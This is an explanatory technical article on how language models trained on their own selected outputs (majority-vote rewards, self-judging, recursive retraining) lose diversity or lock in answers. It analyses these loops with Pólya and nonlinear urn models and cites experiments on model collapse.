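# Rich-get-richer dynamics when AI models select their own outputs

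## How a model comes to train on its own choices

In a self-selection loop, a model repeatedly generates outputs, scores or filters them itself, and changes based on the ones it keeps. Developers run such loops on large language models largely because people cannot mark everything the models write. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the substitutes for human marking, including reusable judges, signals from the model's own output and automatic checks.

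In this loop, an output selected in one round becomes more likely in the next, so it has more chances to be selected again. Probability theorists call any such rule reinforcement and have studied it since the 1920s. The term is broader than "reinforcement learning", the family of methods that use a reward to train a model, although many of the loops below use those methods too.

### One round, three answers

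Take one mathematics problem and a model that gives answer A with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.35 and C with probability 0.25. B is correct. These three numbers are the model's policy for the problem. The network computes them from logits, one unnormalised score per answer. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, so only the differences between logits matter. A leads B here by ln(0.40/0.35), or about 0.13. (Real models usually write out some reasoning first, and the probability of an answer is then the total over all the texts that end in it.)

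The chance that one sample from this policy is correct, called pass@1, is 0.35. The chance that at least one of k samples is correct, called pass@k, is 1 − 0.65^k, or 0.97 for eight samples. A model can therefore be wrong on most samples and still produce at least one correct answer in almost every set of eight.

The model answers a problem eight times, giving A four times, B three times and C once. There is no answer key, so the training program treats the most frequent answer, A, as correct. Each A earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use this method with 16 problems per round and 32 answers per problem. They take one training step on the rewards, then repeat the process with the updated model.

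The training step is a policy gradient. It changes the network's parameters to raise the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its advantage, meaning its reward minus a baseline. Older methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no second network. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each A has an advantage of +1 and every other sample has an advantage of −1.

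*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how this changes the logits if each answer has its own. Let N be the number of times an answer came up, G the group size, f the share of the group that earned the reward, η the step size and ω the scaling by the standard deviation. The rewarded answer's logit rises by η·ω·(N/G)·(1 − f), and every other answer's logit falls by η·ω·(N/G)·f. With η = 0.1 and ω = 2, A gains 0.05, B loses 0.0375 and C loses 0.0125. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those that the same eight samples would have produced with an answer key.

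| Answer | Start | Times sampled | After a majority-vote update | After an answer-key update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.400 | 4 | 0.419 | 0.385 |
| B (correct) | 0.350 | 3 | 0.336 | 0.367 |
| C (wrong) | 0.250 | 1 | 0.246 | 0.248 |

The two columns use the same samples and update rule, and differ only in the source of the score. The direction of the majority-vote update also depends on luck. The group above has a probability of 7.7%, while a group with three As, four Bs and one C has a probability of 6.7% and would have pushed the update towards B.

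*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls the majority-vote step a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. It shows that if training ran to completion on a single round's majority answer, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the current policy, the odds of that answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β). At β = 1, the probability of A would rise from 0.40 to 0.64. Actual training takes one step per round and produces only part of that increase, but each round starts where the last one ended.

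Some methods make the selection more explicit. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the rejected responses and trains on the chosen ones as if they were human examples. Preference training keeps both a chosen and a rejected response and trains on the contrast between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form, DPO, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, find that the rejected response dominates the loss, and that DPO often has difficulty raising the absolute probability of the chosen response.

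This process becomes a loop only if the next batch of samples comes from the updated model. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One drew all its samples from the starting model, and the other drew them from the model as it changed. The two scored about the same early on, but the second later scored clearly higher. Developers therefore have a good practical reason to sample from the updated model, and doing so also lets the outputs selected in one round affect which outputs are sampled in the next.

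Once a policy has concentrated on one answer, it can stop learning under GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if every sample in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however many of the samples were wrong. In the example, eight As in a row would leave the policy unchanged. Even an answer key would not help if all eight were wrong, because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes, a problem with no correct sample offers no successful reasoning to reinforce.

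### Where the score comes from

In the simplest loop, plain retraining, nothing scores the outputs. A developer fits a model to data, samples from it, fits the next model to those samples, and repeats. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this as alternating between "Fit" and "Sample". Answers are still reinforced, because one that is sampled too often by chance in one generation starts the next with a larger share. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with the first formal account of the resulting decay, which they demonstrated in a language model with 125 million parameters.

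A second source is how often the model gives an answer, or how confident it is in that answer. He and colleagues separate rewards for agreement among several samples, such as the majority vote, from rewards for certainty within one sample, such as low entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). A pure agreement reward gives each sample a score equal to the probability that another sample has the same answer. In the example, that is 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C, which are the policy's own probabilities. The case for using this reward is empirical. Shafayat and colleagues start from earlier findings that the most frequent answer is right more often than a single sample is, which holds on average over many problems but not on the example problem.

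A model can also judge its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model scores four of its responses from 0 to 5, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected pair for DPO. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) also replaces the separate reward model with the model being trained, which grades answers to medical questions against a rubric. A judge can in principle prefer an answer the model gives less often, which a vote count can do only by luck. But the same parameters produce both the answers and the scores, so their errors may not be independent.

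Finally, the score can come from an outside check: an answer key, a test suite that runs the code, or a program that verifies proofs. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is a useful comparison to self-selection, though not strictly a case of it, because the model still supplies the samples and an answer can be rewarded only if the model produces it. Even a perfect check does not protect variety. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO gives all correct responses in a group the same advantage, so the reward does not push the model to spread its answers evenly among them. If a problem has two valid solutions, the score does not stop the model from dropping one.

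### The loop as an urn

The standard model of reinforcement is an urn of coloured balls. In the original version, which Pólya helped to introduce in 1923, the urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reviews this urn and its many variants, including urns that add balls of colours other than the one drawn and urns that receive new colours from outside. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a version in which the probability of adding a ball of one colour can be any function of that colour's current share, called the urn function, so the leading colour's chance of being added can be higher or lower than its share.

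| In the urn | In the self-selection loop |
|---|---|
| Colours | Candidate answers to a problem |
| Balls of one colour | Probability weight on an answer, or stored examples of it |
| Draws | Samples from the policy |
| Urn function | Sampling and scoring together: the chance that the next update favours an answer, given its present share |
| Added balls | Updates to the parameters, or new examples in a dataset or memory |
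| Balls from outside | Fresh data, or exploration: anything in the reward, loss or update that keeps probability spread over several answers |

The rich-get-richer description fits most closely where outputs accumulate, as in a growing memory of past solutions, and fits a network's parameters more loosely.

Updating one answer in a network can change the logits of the others, because they all depend on the same parameters, whereas adding a ball of one colour to an urn doesn't change the number of balls of other colours. Hwang and colleagues show that an update to a trailing answer can change the gap between the two leading answers, sometimes enough to change which one wins. Training on one problem can also change the answers to another, which a model with a separate urn for each problem cannot represent. For example, He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on six problems,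 one at a time, choosing problems on which the highest-rewarded sample was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to correct.

Training can also lower a weight. In the worked example, B came up three times and lost probability each time, whereas in Pólya's urn drawing a colour can only add balls of that colour. Pemantle's generalised urns allow some losses, since the person drawing may keep the ball, but a colour that wasn't drawn never loses one.

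Pólya's urn and a training run also differ in how much each step changes. The thousandth ball added to the urn changes the shares far less than the third did, because the urn holds many more balls by then. In a training run with a constant step size, a late update to the logits can be as large as an early one. When early luck decides the outcome of such a run, the explanation has to be the scoring rule or the shape of the softmax, because the run has no equivalent of the urn's growing total.

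### Three outcomes under one name

Researchers call the bad endings of these loops "collapse", but they define the word differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers on model collapse by hand and found eight definitions, including shrinking variance, the loss of rare cases, and error that grows without limit. Because of such differences, two research groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph of an image model, in which the error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. One group called it collapse because the error had risen, while the other disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

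For a loop that selects answers, three outcomes need separate names.

Loss of variety means the policy concentrates on one or very few outputs, which may be good ones. In the example, a policy with 0.98 on B has lost nearly all its variety and answers almost perfectly. But the loss can hurt when a model gets many attempts at a problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with an outside check. Training raised pass@1, but with enough samples the untrained models overtook the trained ones on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of them before training than after, at 128 attempts each. Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the hardest problems solved on another benchmark.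 For 24 of 25, they found at least one valid derivation from the untrained model. Pass@k is still an indirect measure of variety, since it falls only when correct answers stop appearing among the samples.

Lock-in on a wrong answer reduces both variety and accuracy. If the wrong answer A reaches a probability of 0.98 and the correct answer B falls to 0.01, pass@1 drops from 0.35 to 0.01 and pass@8 from 0.97 to 0.08. Lock-in means that another answer is very unlikely to overtake the leader. Hwang and colleagues count a question as locked once one answer reaches a probability of 0.95. To test whether this was premature, they continued some runs to 300 steps, and no other answer overtook the winner in any of the 1,792 decided questions.

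In shared collapse, a model gives the same answer to many different problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw this after long training on majority votes, when their model wrote near-random text followed by one stock answer, almost regardless of the question. The collapse shows up only when answers are compared across problems, because each problem viewed alone would appear to have locked in separately.

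He et al. report other failures that affect the text more than the answer. A reward equal to the product of the word probabilities shortens responses until little is left, and a reward for low average entropy fills them with repetition.

The starting policy probably helps decide which of these outcomes a loop reaches. When He and colleagues trained their small model on 25 problems separately, with low entropy as the reward, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training made the model surer of the answer it already favoured. But if two answers start with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, a few samples can reverse their order, so group size and step size should matter too. So should the accuracy of the score, the supply of outside material, and how strongly the network links one problem to another. The direct tests of these factors are mostly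 from 2025 and 2026 and use models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

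## Retraining without scores as a Pólya urn

Plain retraining is the easiest loop to analyse because nothing scores the outputs. If each model copies its data faithfully, no answer has a systematic advantage, and the answers' shares change only through random sampling (neutral drift). The effect of this randomness depends mainly on what the developer does with the old data.

### Pólya's urn

Suppose an urn holds T balls and a share x of them are red. The next draw adds a red ball with probability x, so the expected number of red balls becomes Tx + x out of T + 1, and the expected share is (Tx + x)/(T + 1) = x. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A colour with more balls is drawn more often, but on average only often enough to keep its share the same.

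The share of red balls still wanders at first, but Pemantle gives the standard result that it always converges to a random limit. If the urn starts with a red and b black balls, the limit has a Beta distribution, with density proportional to x^(a−1)·(1−x)^(b−1). With one ball of each colour, the density is flat, so the share of red is as likely to end up near 5% as near 50%.

Most of the variation in red's long-run share comes from the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the number of red balls after n draws is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1. The variance of red's share is then n/(12(n + 2)), which approaches 1/12 as n grows. It reaches half of that limit after two draws and five sixths after ten. If 8 of the 12 balls are red after ten draws, red will hold the majority in the long run with probability 0.89. Black still keeps a positive share,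 so one option can lock in its lead without the others disappearing.

Chance affects the final share less when the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with 50 of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share is only 5 percentage points.

The order of the draws has no effect on their probability. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so does any other order of two reds and one black. By a theorem of de Finetti, the draws therefore behave exactly like tosses of a coin whose bias someone picked at random beforehand. Someone who saw only one urn's record could not tell whether red's 70% came from early luck or from a fixed property of the urn. By the same reasoning, a model's stable preference for an answer is weak evidence that the answer ever had any merit.

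### Replacing the data

In the best-known experiments on model collapse, each generation discards the previous data. This resembles the Wright-Fisher model from genetics, in which N random draws from one generation make up the whole of the next. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that the match is exact when the language model is a table of word frequencies. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies the Wright-Fisher model to any learner that reproduces the frequencies in its training sample.

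Let diversity H be the probability that two independent samples give different answers, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. For the policy with 0.40 on A, 0.35 on B and 0.25 on C, H is 0.655. If two items are picked at random, with replacement, from a new dataset of N samples, they are the same item with probability 1/N and therefore agree. Otherwise they are separate draws from the old policy and differ with probability H. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N in every generation.

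With N = 100, diversity falls by 1% per generation, so half of it is gone after 69 generations and more than 99% after 500. Eventually only one answer remains. Each answer's share is a martingale that must end at either 0 or 1, so its chance of being the one that remains equals its initial share, which is 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C.

B is the correct answer, so pass@1 starts at 0.35, and its average over many runs stays there. But retraining makes the model always right in 35% of runs and always wrong in the rest. Average pass@8 therefore falls from 0.97 to 0.35, a loss that average pass@1 doesn't show.

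Rare answers disappear first. An answer with probability p is missing from a batch of M samples with probability (1 − p)^M, which is about 37% for a one-in-a-hundred answer and a batch of 100. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that a word occurring λ times in the original data is still present after k generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A word with ten occurrences therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten generations and at least a 9.5% chance of surviving a hundred. The number of generations a word lasts is roughly proportional to its original count, so common words in a large corpus should last for a great many generations.

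*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term "total collapse" for the end state, in which a single token has all the probability. Suresh and colleagues quote the paper's bound for the case of two options. Both are still present after k generations with probability at least 4p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N)^k, where p is the starting probability of one option and N is the number of samples per generation. If the options start equally likely and N = 100, the bound is about 37% after 100 generations.

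Replacing only part of the data in each generation slows the loss of diversity. Riis finds that if a fresh batch of M samples replaces a fraction α of the data, the variance added per generation is multiplied by α². Replacing a tenth of the data with a batch of 100 would remove 0.01% of the diversity per generation instead of 1%. But that percentage stays the same in every generation, so the losses still add up until one option is left.

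### Keeping the data

Suppose instead that the developer starts with 100 real examples, adds 100 samples in each generation, and fits every new model to the whole pool. The samples from generation t make up 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so their effect on the shares is scaled down by that fraction. Diversity depends on squared shares, so the expected proportional loss in generation t is 1/(N(t + 1)²), where N = 100. These losses shrink fast enough that their sum over infinitely many generations is finite, about 0.64% of the original diversity.

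| Generations | Diversity left if samples replace the data | Diversity left if samples accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.00% | 99.75% |
| 10 | 90.44% | 99.44% |
| 100 | 36.60% | 99.37% |
| 500 | 0.66% | 99.36% |

The accumulating pool is a Pólya urn that receives 100 balls at a time. Because it starts large, the proportions it converges to are random only within a narrow range.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same series in linear regression, where each model learns from the outputs of earlier ones. If new data replace the old, the test error after n rounds is n times its first-round value. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a large family of standard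 statistical models. *Context Collapse* strengthened earlier results for regression and for fitting a bell curve, which described the average run, into results that hold with probability 1.

A growing dataset is not enough to prevent collapse if the old data still disappear. Suppose generation t discards everything and draws 100·t new samples from the latest model. The losses of diversity are then 1/100, 1/200, 1/300 and so on, which have no finite sum, so only one answer eventually remains. But losing half of the diversity would take more than 10^29 generations, so the collapse may never be visible in practice.

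Accumulation also dilutes the original data, whose share of the pool falls towards zero. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast the bounded-error results with work by Dohmatob and colleagues, who argue that performance suffers as long as the synthetic share does not vanish. The disagreement arises largely because the two groups make different comparisons. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare error across generations and find that it does not keep growing under accumulation, while Dohmatob and colleagues compare against a model trained on real data and find that a larger training set no longer closes the gap when a synthetic share persists.

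Developers may also train on a fixed-size sample of the pool, because training on all of it costs more each time. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites experiments by Kazdan and colleagues in which models trained this way degraded slowly.

### Samples from outside

Replacing the data each generation does not have to lead to a single answer if some of the new samples come from outside the model. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) analyses a loop in which each sample comes from a fixed outside source with probability a, and from the current model otherwise.

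If a is zero, the distribution converges to a single, randomly chosen point. The proof uses the martingale property. The frequencies stay between 0 and 1 and their expected values do not change, so they must converge, and the process can only settle where all the samples are identical. For any a greater than zero, the distribution keeps fluctuating, and its long-run average equals the outside source. Borkar calls this "degeneration" because the samples are noisier than direct samples from the source.

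The theorem sets no minimum on how much variety the second regime keeps. With N = 100 and one sample in 10,000 from outside, the argument used above for H gives an average diversity of about 2% of the source's. Such a model gives a single answer nearly all the time, and occasionally an outside sample starts a switch to another. It has not collapsed in Borkar's sense, but a user could hardly tell it from a model that has.

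Gilestro calculates how much outside data is needed to preserve diversity. If each generation combines n samples from the previous model with m from outside, diversity settles at a fraction m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²) of the source's. For n = 100, one outside sample per generation preserves 66% and ten preserve 95%. When m is much smaller than n, the fraction is close to 2m/(2m + 1), which doesn't depend on n. Ten outside samples per generation preserve about as much diversity in a dataset of a million as in a dataset of a hundred, because the larger dataset drifts more slowly.

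Preserving a particular rare answer takes far more outside samples. If the answer makes up one in 10,000 outside samples on average, a developer needs about 10,000 samples per generation for a 63% chance of including it at least once. A model's outputs can therefore remain highly diverse overall while most rare answers disappear. In a self-selection loop, the correct answer to a hard problem may be among those lost.

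Outside support works much more slowly in an urn that keeps growing, because the growth that protects variety in a pool also protects an early imbalance. In Friedman's urn, every draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other. Pemantle notes that the shares always converge to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. But in that case the urn would have to grow by a factor of about 10^150 to halve the expected gap from one half.

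### Tests on trained models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the subject wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every block of 64 tokens, and these continuations became the next training set. After the first round of training, on real data, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 34 on real text. Over nine generations without the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation retained a random 10% of the original data, the rise was small, although those runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

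This experiment is a poor test of neutral drift. The model generated its text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to probability. Common phrasing therefore had an advantage that didn't depend on luck, which makes the loop closer to a nonlinear urn than to Pólya's.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a dataset of the same size to train its successor. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

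| Model | First model | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The accumulated runs had more data and more training steps, which could explain part of their advantage. To test this, the researchers also replaced the data with ever larger synthetic sets that matched the size of the growing pool. The small GPT-2 then reached 2.18, better than 2.39 but much worse than 1.74. Keeping the old data evidently helps for reasons beyond quantity. Accumulation gave weaker protection for images of faces, where error still rose slowly and details such as glasses became rarer.

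These results go in the direction the urn predicts, but they are larger than it predicts. With 470 million tokens per generation, the frequencies of single words would barely drift over four rounds. Part of the explanation may be that language models learn which words follow which contexts, and most long contexts occur only a few times. Riis demonstrates this with a model that predicts each word from the previous two, trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Over ten generations, rare contexts vanished and the model fell back on shorter ones, which made the text more generic. The other likely cause is imperfect fitting, which the urn leaves out.

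Gilestro measured that second cause by comparing trained networks with the exact process. Two small sequence models spread some probability onto items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image model did the opposite and favoured its most common outputs. It started with 30 kinds of handwritten digit and was down to one within 15 generations, but it kept all 30 when 10% of the images in each generation were real.

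Reusing random seeds can also produce a collapse that looks like drift. Urn models assume a fresh random draw each time, but some pipelines use the same seeds in every generation. *Break Step* (2026) found that seven model checkpoints quickly lost word diversity with reused seeds but kept it with independent ones. Reports of very fast collapse are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they set the seeds.

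The largest models in these tests are from the OLMo-2 family. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters for three more rounds, each on a billion tokens that the current model had written. They started the texts from nothing, or from 3 or 64 tokens of real text. The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. By the third round, perplexity on the original training data had risen in every setting.

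Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity between pairs of texts, also fell. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it went from 0.242 to between 0.195 and 0.218. The lowest figure came from the runs that started with 64 real tokens, so real prompts did not make up for the lack of real training data. A control with a billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, which suggests that the synthetic text caused the decline rather than the extra training.

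These losses are small, as expected when each round starts from the previous model's weights and adds relatively little text. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent to naive self-training, but the steady decline over three rounds doesn't establish where it ends. They also found no consistent relationship between diversity and benchmark scores, so the lost diversity may not have caused the lower scores.

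### Fewer words, used more evenly

In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on its own output for nine generations, with five random seeds. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the first, which fits the urn model. But the most common words also became less dominant, with "the" falling from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%, and neutral drift cannot explain this.

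In a neutral urn, the expected share of "the" would not change. Chance could move it, but not this far. Even with only 13,000 independent words per generation, nine generations of drift would typically shift it by about 0.6 percentage points. The probability that two randomly chosen words match, which is one minus the diversity H, should rise in a neutral urn. Instead it fell by nearly half. The most common words lost share, and many of the rarest disappeared. Srivastava reports the fall in matching probability as a gain of 0.91 bits in collision entropy, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability.

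The outcome depended heavily on the temperature used to generate the training text. Temperatures below 1 favour likely words, and those above 1 favour unlikely ones. The changes below come from longer samples of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 words, which is why the loss of distinct words at temperature 1 is larger than 24%.

| Temperature | Distinct words | Collision entropy | Perplexity on human text |
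|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −87% | −0.89 bits | 7.8 times higher |
| 1.0 | −43% | +0.94 bits | 3.8 times higher |
| 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 bits | 8.1 times higher |

At temperature 0.9, the loop fits the rich-get-richer description, with rare words vanishing and common ones taking over. At 1.1 both trends reverse, but the text still gets worse. If a model copied unlimited samples exactly, temperature 1 would leave every word's share unchanged. In GPT-2, the measures reversed direction at different temperatures, from about 0.93 for the dominance of the most common word to about 1.04 for the number of distinct words. Repeated fitting evidently adds a bias that affects common and rare words differently.

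The pattern also changes with the unit counted. With the 50 most common words excluded, every measure of word diversity fell at temperature 1. Repeated three-word phrases became more dominant while single words became less dominant. The leading colours in the urn therefore appear to lose share if colours represent words, but gain it if they represent phrases.

The split between fewer words and more even use is not specific to self-training either. Fine-tuning the same kind of model on human books also produced it, even as perplexity on held-out human text improved. With sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1, at least a weak version of the split appeared in five of ten settings with other languages, models and training methods. The urn is still a useful baseline for how much change chance alone can cause, but a trained network's most common outputs can become more or less frequent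 for reasons unrelated to chance or their existing share.

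## Nonlinear urns and the condition for a single winner

In Pólya's urn, a colour's chance of gaining the next ball equals its share of the balls, so the leading colour's share does not grow on average. Scoring can make it grow. If a majority vote between two answers decides which one to reward, an answer that makes up 60% of the samples wins the vote more than 60% of the time. Probability theorists have worked out which departures from Pólya's rule let several colours survive and which leave a single winner.

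### Where the share can settle

In the urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth, the next ball added is red with probability f(x), where x is red's current share. If the urn holds n balls, the expected share after the next ball is (nx + f(x))/(n + 1), so the expected change is (f(x) − x)/(n + 1). Red's share tends to rise where the graph of f lies above the diagonal y = x and to fall where it lies below.

By the main theorem, which Franchini reviews, the share converges with probability 1 to a point where f(x) = x whenever the urn function f is continuous. In Pólya's urn, every share satisfies this equation, so the limit can be any value from 0 to 1. Most other urn functions satisfy it at only a few points, so chance can affect only which of these points the share converges to.

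Whether red's share can settle at a crossing depends on the direction in which f crosses the diagonal. If f goes from above the diagonal to below it as x increases, red's share tends to rise just to the left of the crossing and fall just to the right, so the crossing attracts the share from both sides. If f goes from below to above, the share tends to move away from the crossing on both sides, and a small lead tends to grow.

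A share exactly on a repelling crossing has no average tendency to leave, but Pemantle shows that the random draws move it away. In an urn of n balls, later draws can move the share by an amount of order 1/√n. With at least some fixed probability, they move it that far from the crossing and the average tendency then carries it further away before chance brings it back. The same minimum probability applies however large the urn is, so the probability of converging to the crossing is zero.

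An urn function can also touch the diagonal without crossing it. The share can then settle at the touching point only by approaching from the side where it drifts towards the point, and only if the drift is weak. According to Pemantle, the share can settle there if the gap between f and the diagonal closes with a slope below 1/2, but not if the slope is above 1/2.

### A majority of three

Suppose someone draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and then adds one ball of the colour that came up at least twice. Red wins with three reds, which has probability x³, or with exactly two, which has probability 3x²(1 − x). The urn function is therefore

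f(x) = x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³.

Subtracting x gives

f(x) − x = x(3x − 2x² − 1) = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

This is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1. It is negative between 0 and 1/2 and positive between 1/2 and 1, so a colour's share is pushed away from 1/2 and towards 0 or 1. One colour's share must therefore converge to 1. With a single draw instead of three, there would be no vote and the procedure would be Pólya's urn, in which both colours keep a lasting share.

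The takeover can still be slow. Franchini's formula for the average path of the share x implies that, for this urn, (2x − 1)²/(x(1 − x)) grows in proportion to the number of balls. Along this path, an urn that is 60% red has to grow about a hundredfold before red reaches 95%, and one that is 51% red has to grow more than 10,000-fold.

Coexistence can return if new balls sometimes go against the vote. In a version that Franchini analyses, each new ball matches the majority of three with probability p and has the opposite colour otherwise. If p is below 5/6, each colour's share converges to one half. Above 5/6, the shares converge to unequal values. At p = 0.9 these are about 85% and 15%, so one colour keeps a lasting majority but the other survives. The minority disappears only at p = 1.

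### Rubin's clocks

In another family of urns, a colour with k balls is drawn with probability proportional to a weight w(k). Pólya's urn has w(k) = k. Herman Rubin found the condition under which one colour wins every draw from some point on. Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* presents the argument, which replaces the draws with a race between clocks.

1. Give each colour its own clock. When the colour has k balls, the clock waits for a random time and then rings, and the ring adds a ball. The wait has an exponential distribution with rate w(k), so it lasts 1/w(k) on average.
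2. When several exponential clocks run at once, the chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. That is exactly the chance that the urn gives each colour.
3. Exponential waits have no memory, which means that the time a clock has already waited tells nothing about how much longer it will wait. After each ring the race starts afresh with the right probabilities, and the order of the rings reproduces the order of the draws.
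4. Each clock runs independently of the others. For a colour that starts with one ball, the average time needed to gain infinitely many balls is 1/w(1) + 1/w(2) + 1/w(3) + …. If this sum is finite, the clock rings infinitely often within a finite time.
5. Two clocks have zero probability of reaching that point at the same moment. Suppose red's clock gets there first. Red has then gained infinitely many balls and black only finitely many. Every draw from the urn has already happened, so black's later rings correspond to no draws at all.

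If the sum is infinite, no clock reaches such a point, and every colour gains balls forever. So one colour takes all but finitely many draws exactly when the sum of 1/w(k) is finite. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, call this outcome strong monopoly.

The clocks also show why early luck matters so much. With w(k) = k² and one ball of each colour, a clock takes an average of 1.64 time units to gain infinitely many balls. The first wait accounts for 61% of that average and 92% of the variance. In 54% of such urns, the colour that wins the first draw also wins every later draw.

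### Three regimes of reinforcement

Suppose the weight is a power of the number of balls, w(k) = k^γ. The sum of 1/k^γ is finite if γ is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. The urn function gives the same threshold. With two colours, if red's current share is x, the chance of drawing red is x^γ/(x^γ + (1 − x)^γ). The slope of this function at one half is γ, so red's share tends to move away from one half when γ is above 1 and toward it when γ is below 1.

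| Weight w(k) | Sum of 1/w(k) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| k^γ with γ < 1 | Infinite | Equal shares, whatever the start |
| k | Infinite | Random shares, with every colour keeping some |
| k·ln(k + 1) | Infinite | One colour's share tends to 1, but the others still gain balls forever |
| k^γ with γ > 1 | Finite | One colour takes all but finitely many draws |
| e^(ck) with c > 0 | Finite | One colour takes all but finitely many draws |

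Gottfried and Grosskinsky call the outcome in the middle row weak monopoly. The leader's share approaches 100%, but all the other colours still appear occasionally, however long the process runs.

An urn can keep its variety even when one colour leads permanently. Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite a result that the lead changes only finitely many times if and only if the sum of 1/w(k)² is finite. For w(k) = k^γ, this condition holds when γ is above 1/2. When γ is between 1/2 and 1, one colour eventually leads permanently, but its share still falls towards equality with the others.

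Just above γ = 1, a monopoly is certain but may take a very long time. Oliveira shows that the probability that the losing colour gains more than n balls falls in proportion to n^(1−γ). A tenfold increase in n cuts this probability tenfold at γ = 2, but even a thousandfold increase only halves it at γ = 1.1.

Once a lead appears in a large urn, it is hard to reverse. Oliveira proves that a colour with 52% of a large urn is very unlikely ever to fall to 51%. Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote an approximation for large urns that gives the chances for smaller leads. With γ = 2 and 1,000 balls, a colour that leads by 509 to 491 has about an 84% chance of becoming the monopolist. At 518 to 482, the chance is about 98%.

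So far, a colour's only advantage has been how many balls it has. Gottfried and Grosskinsky also multiply each colour's weight by a constant that represents its merit. For example, black's constant could be 20% larger than red's.

- At γ = 0.5, black settles at 59% and red keeps the rest.
- At γ = 1, black's share tends to 100% from any start.
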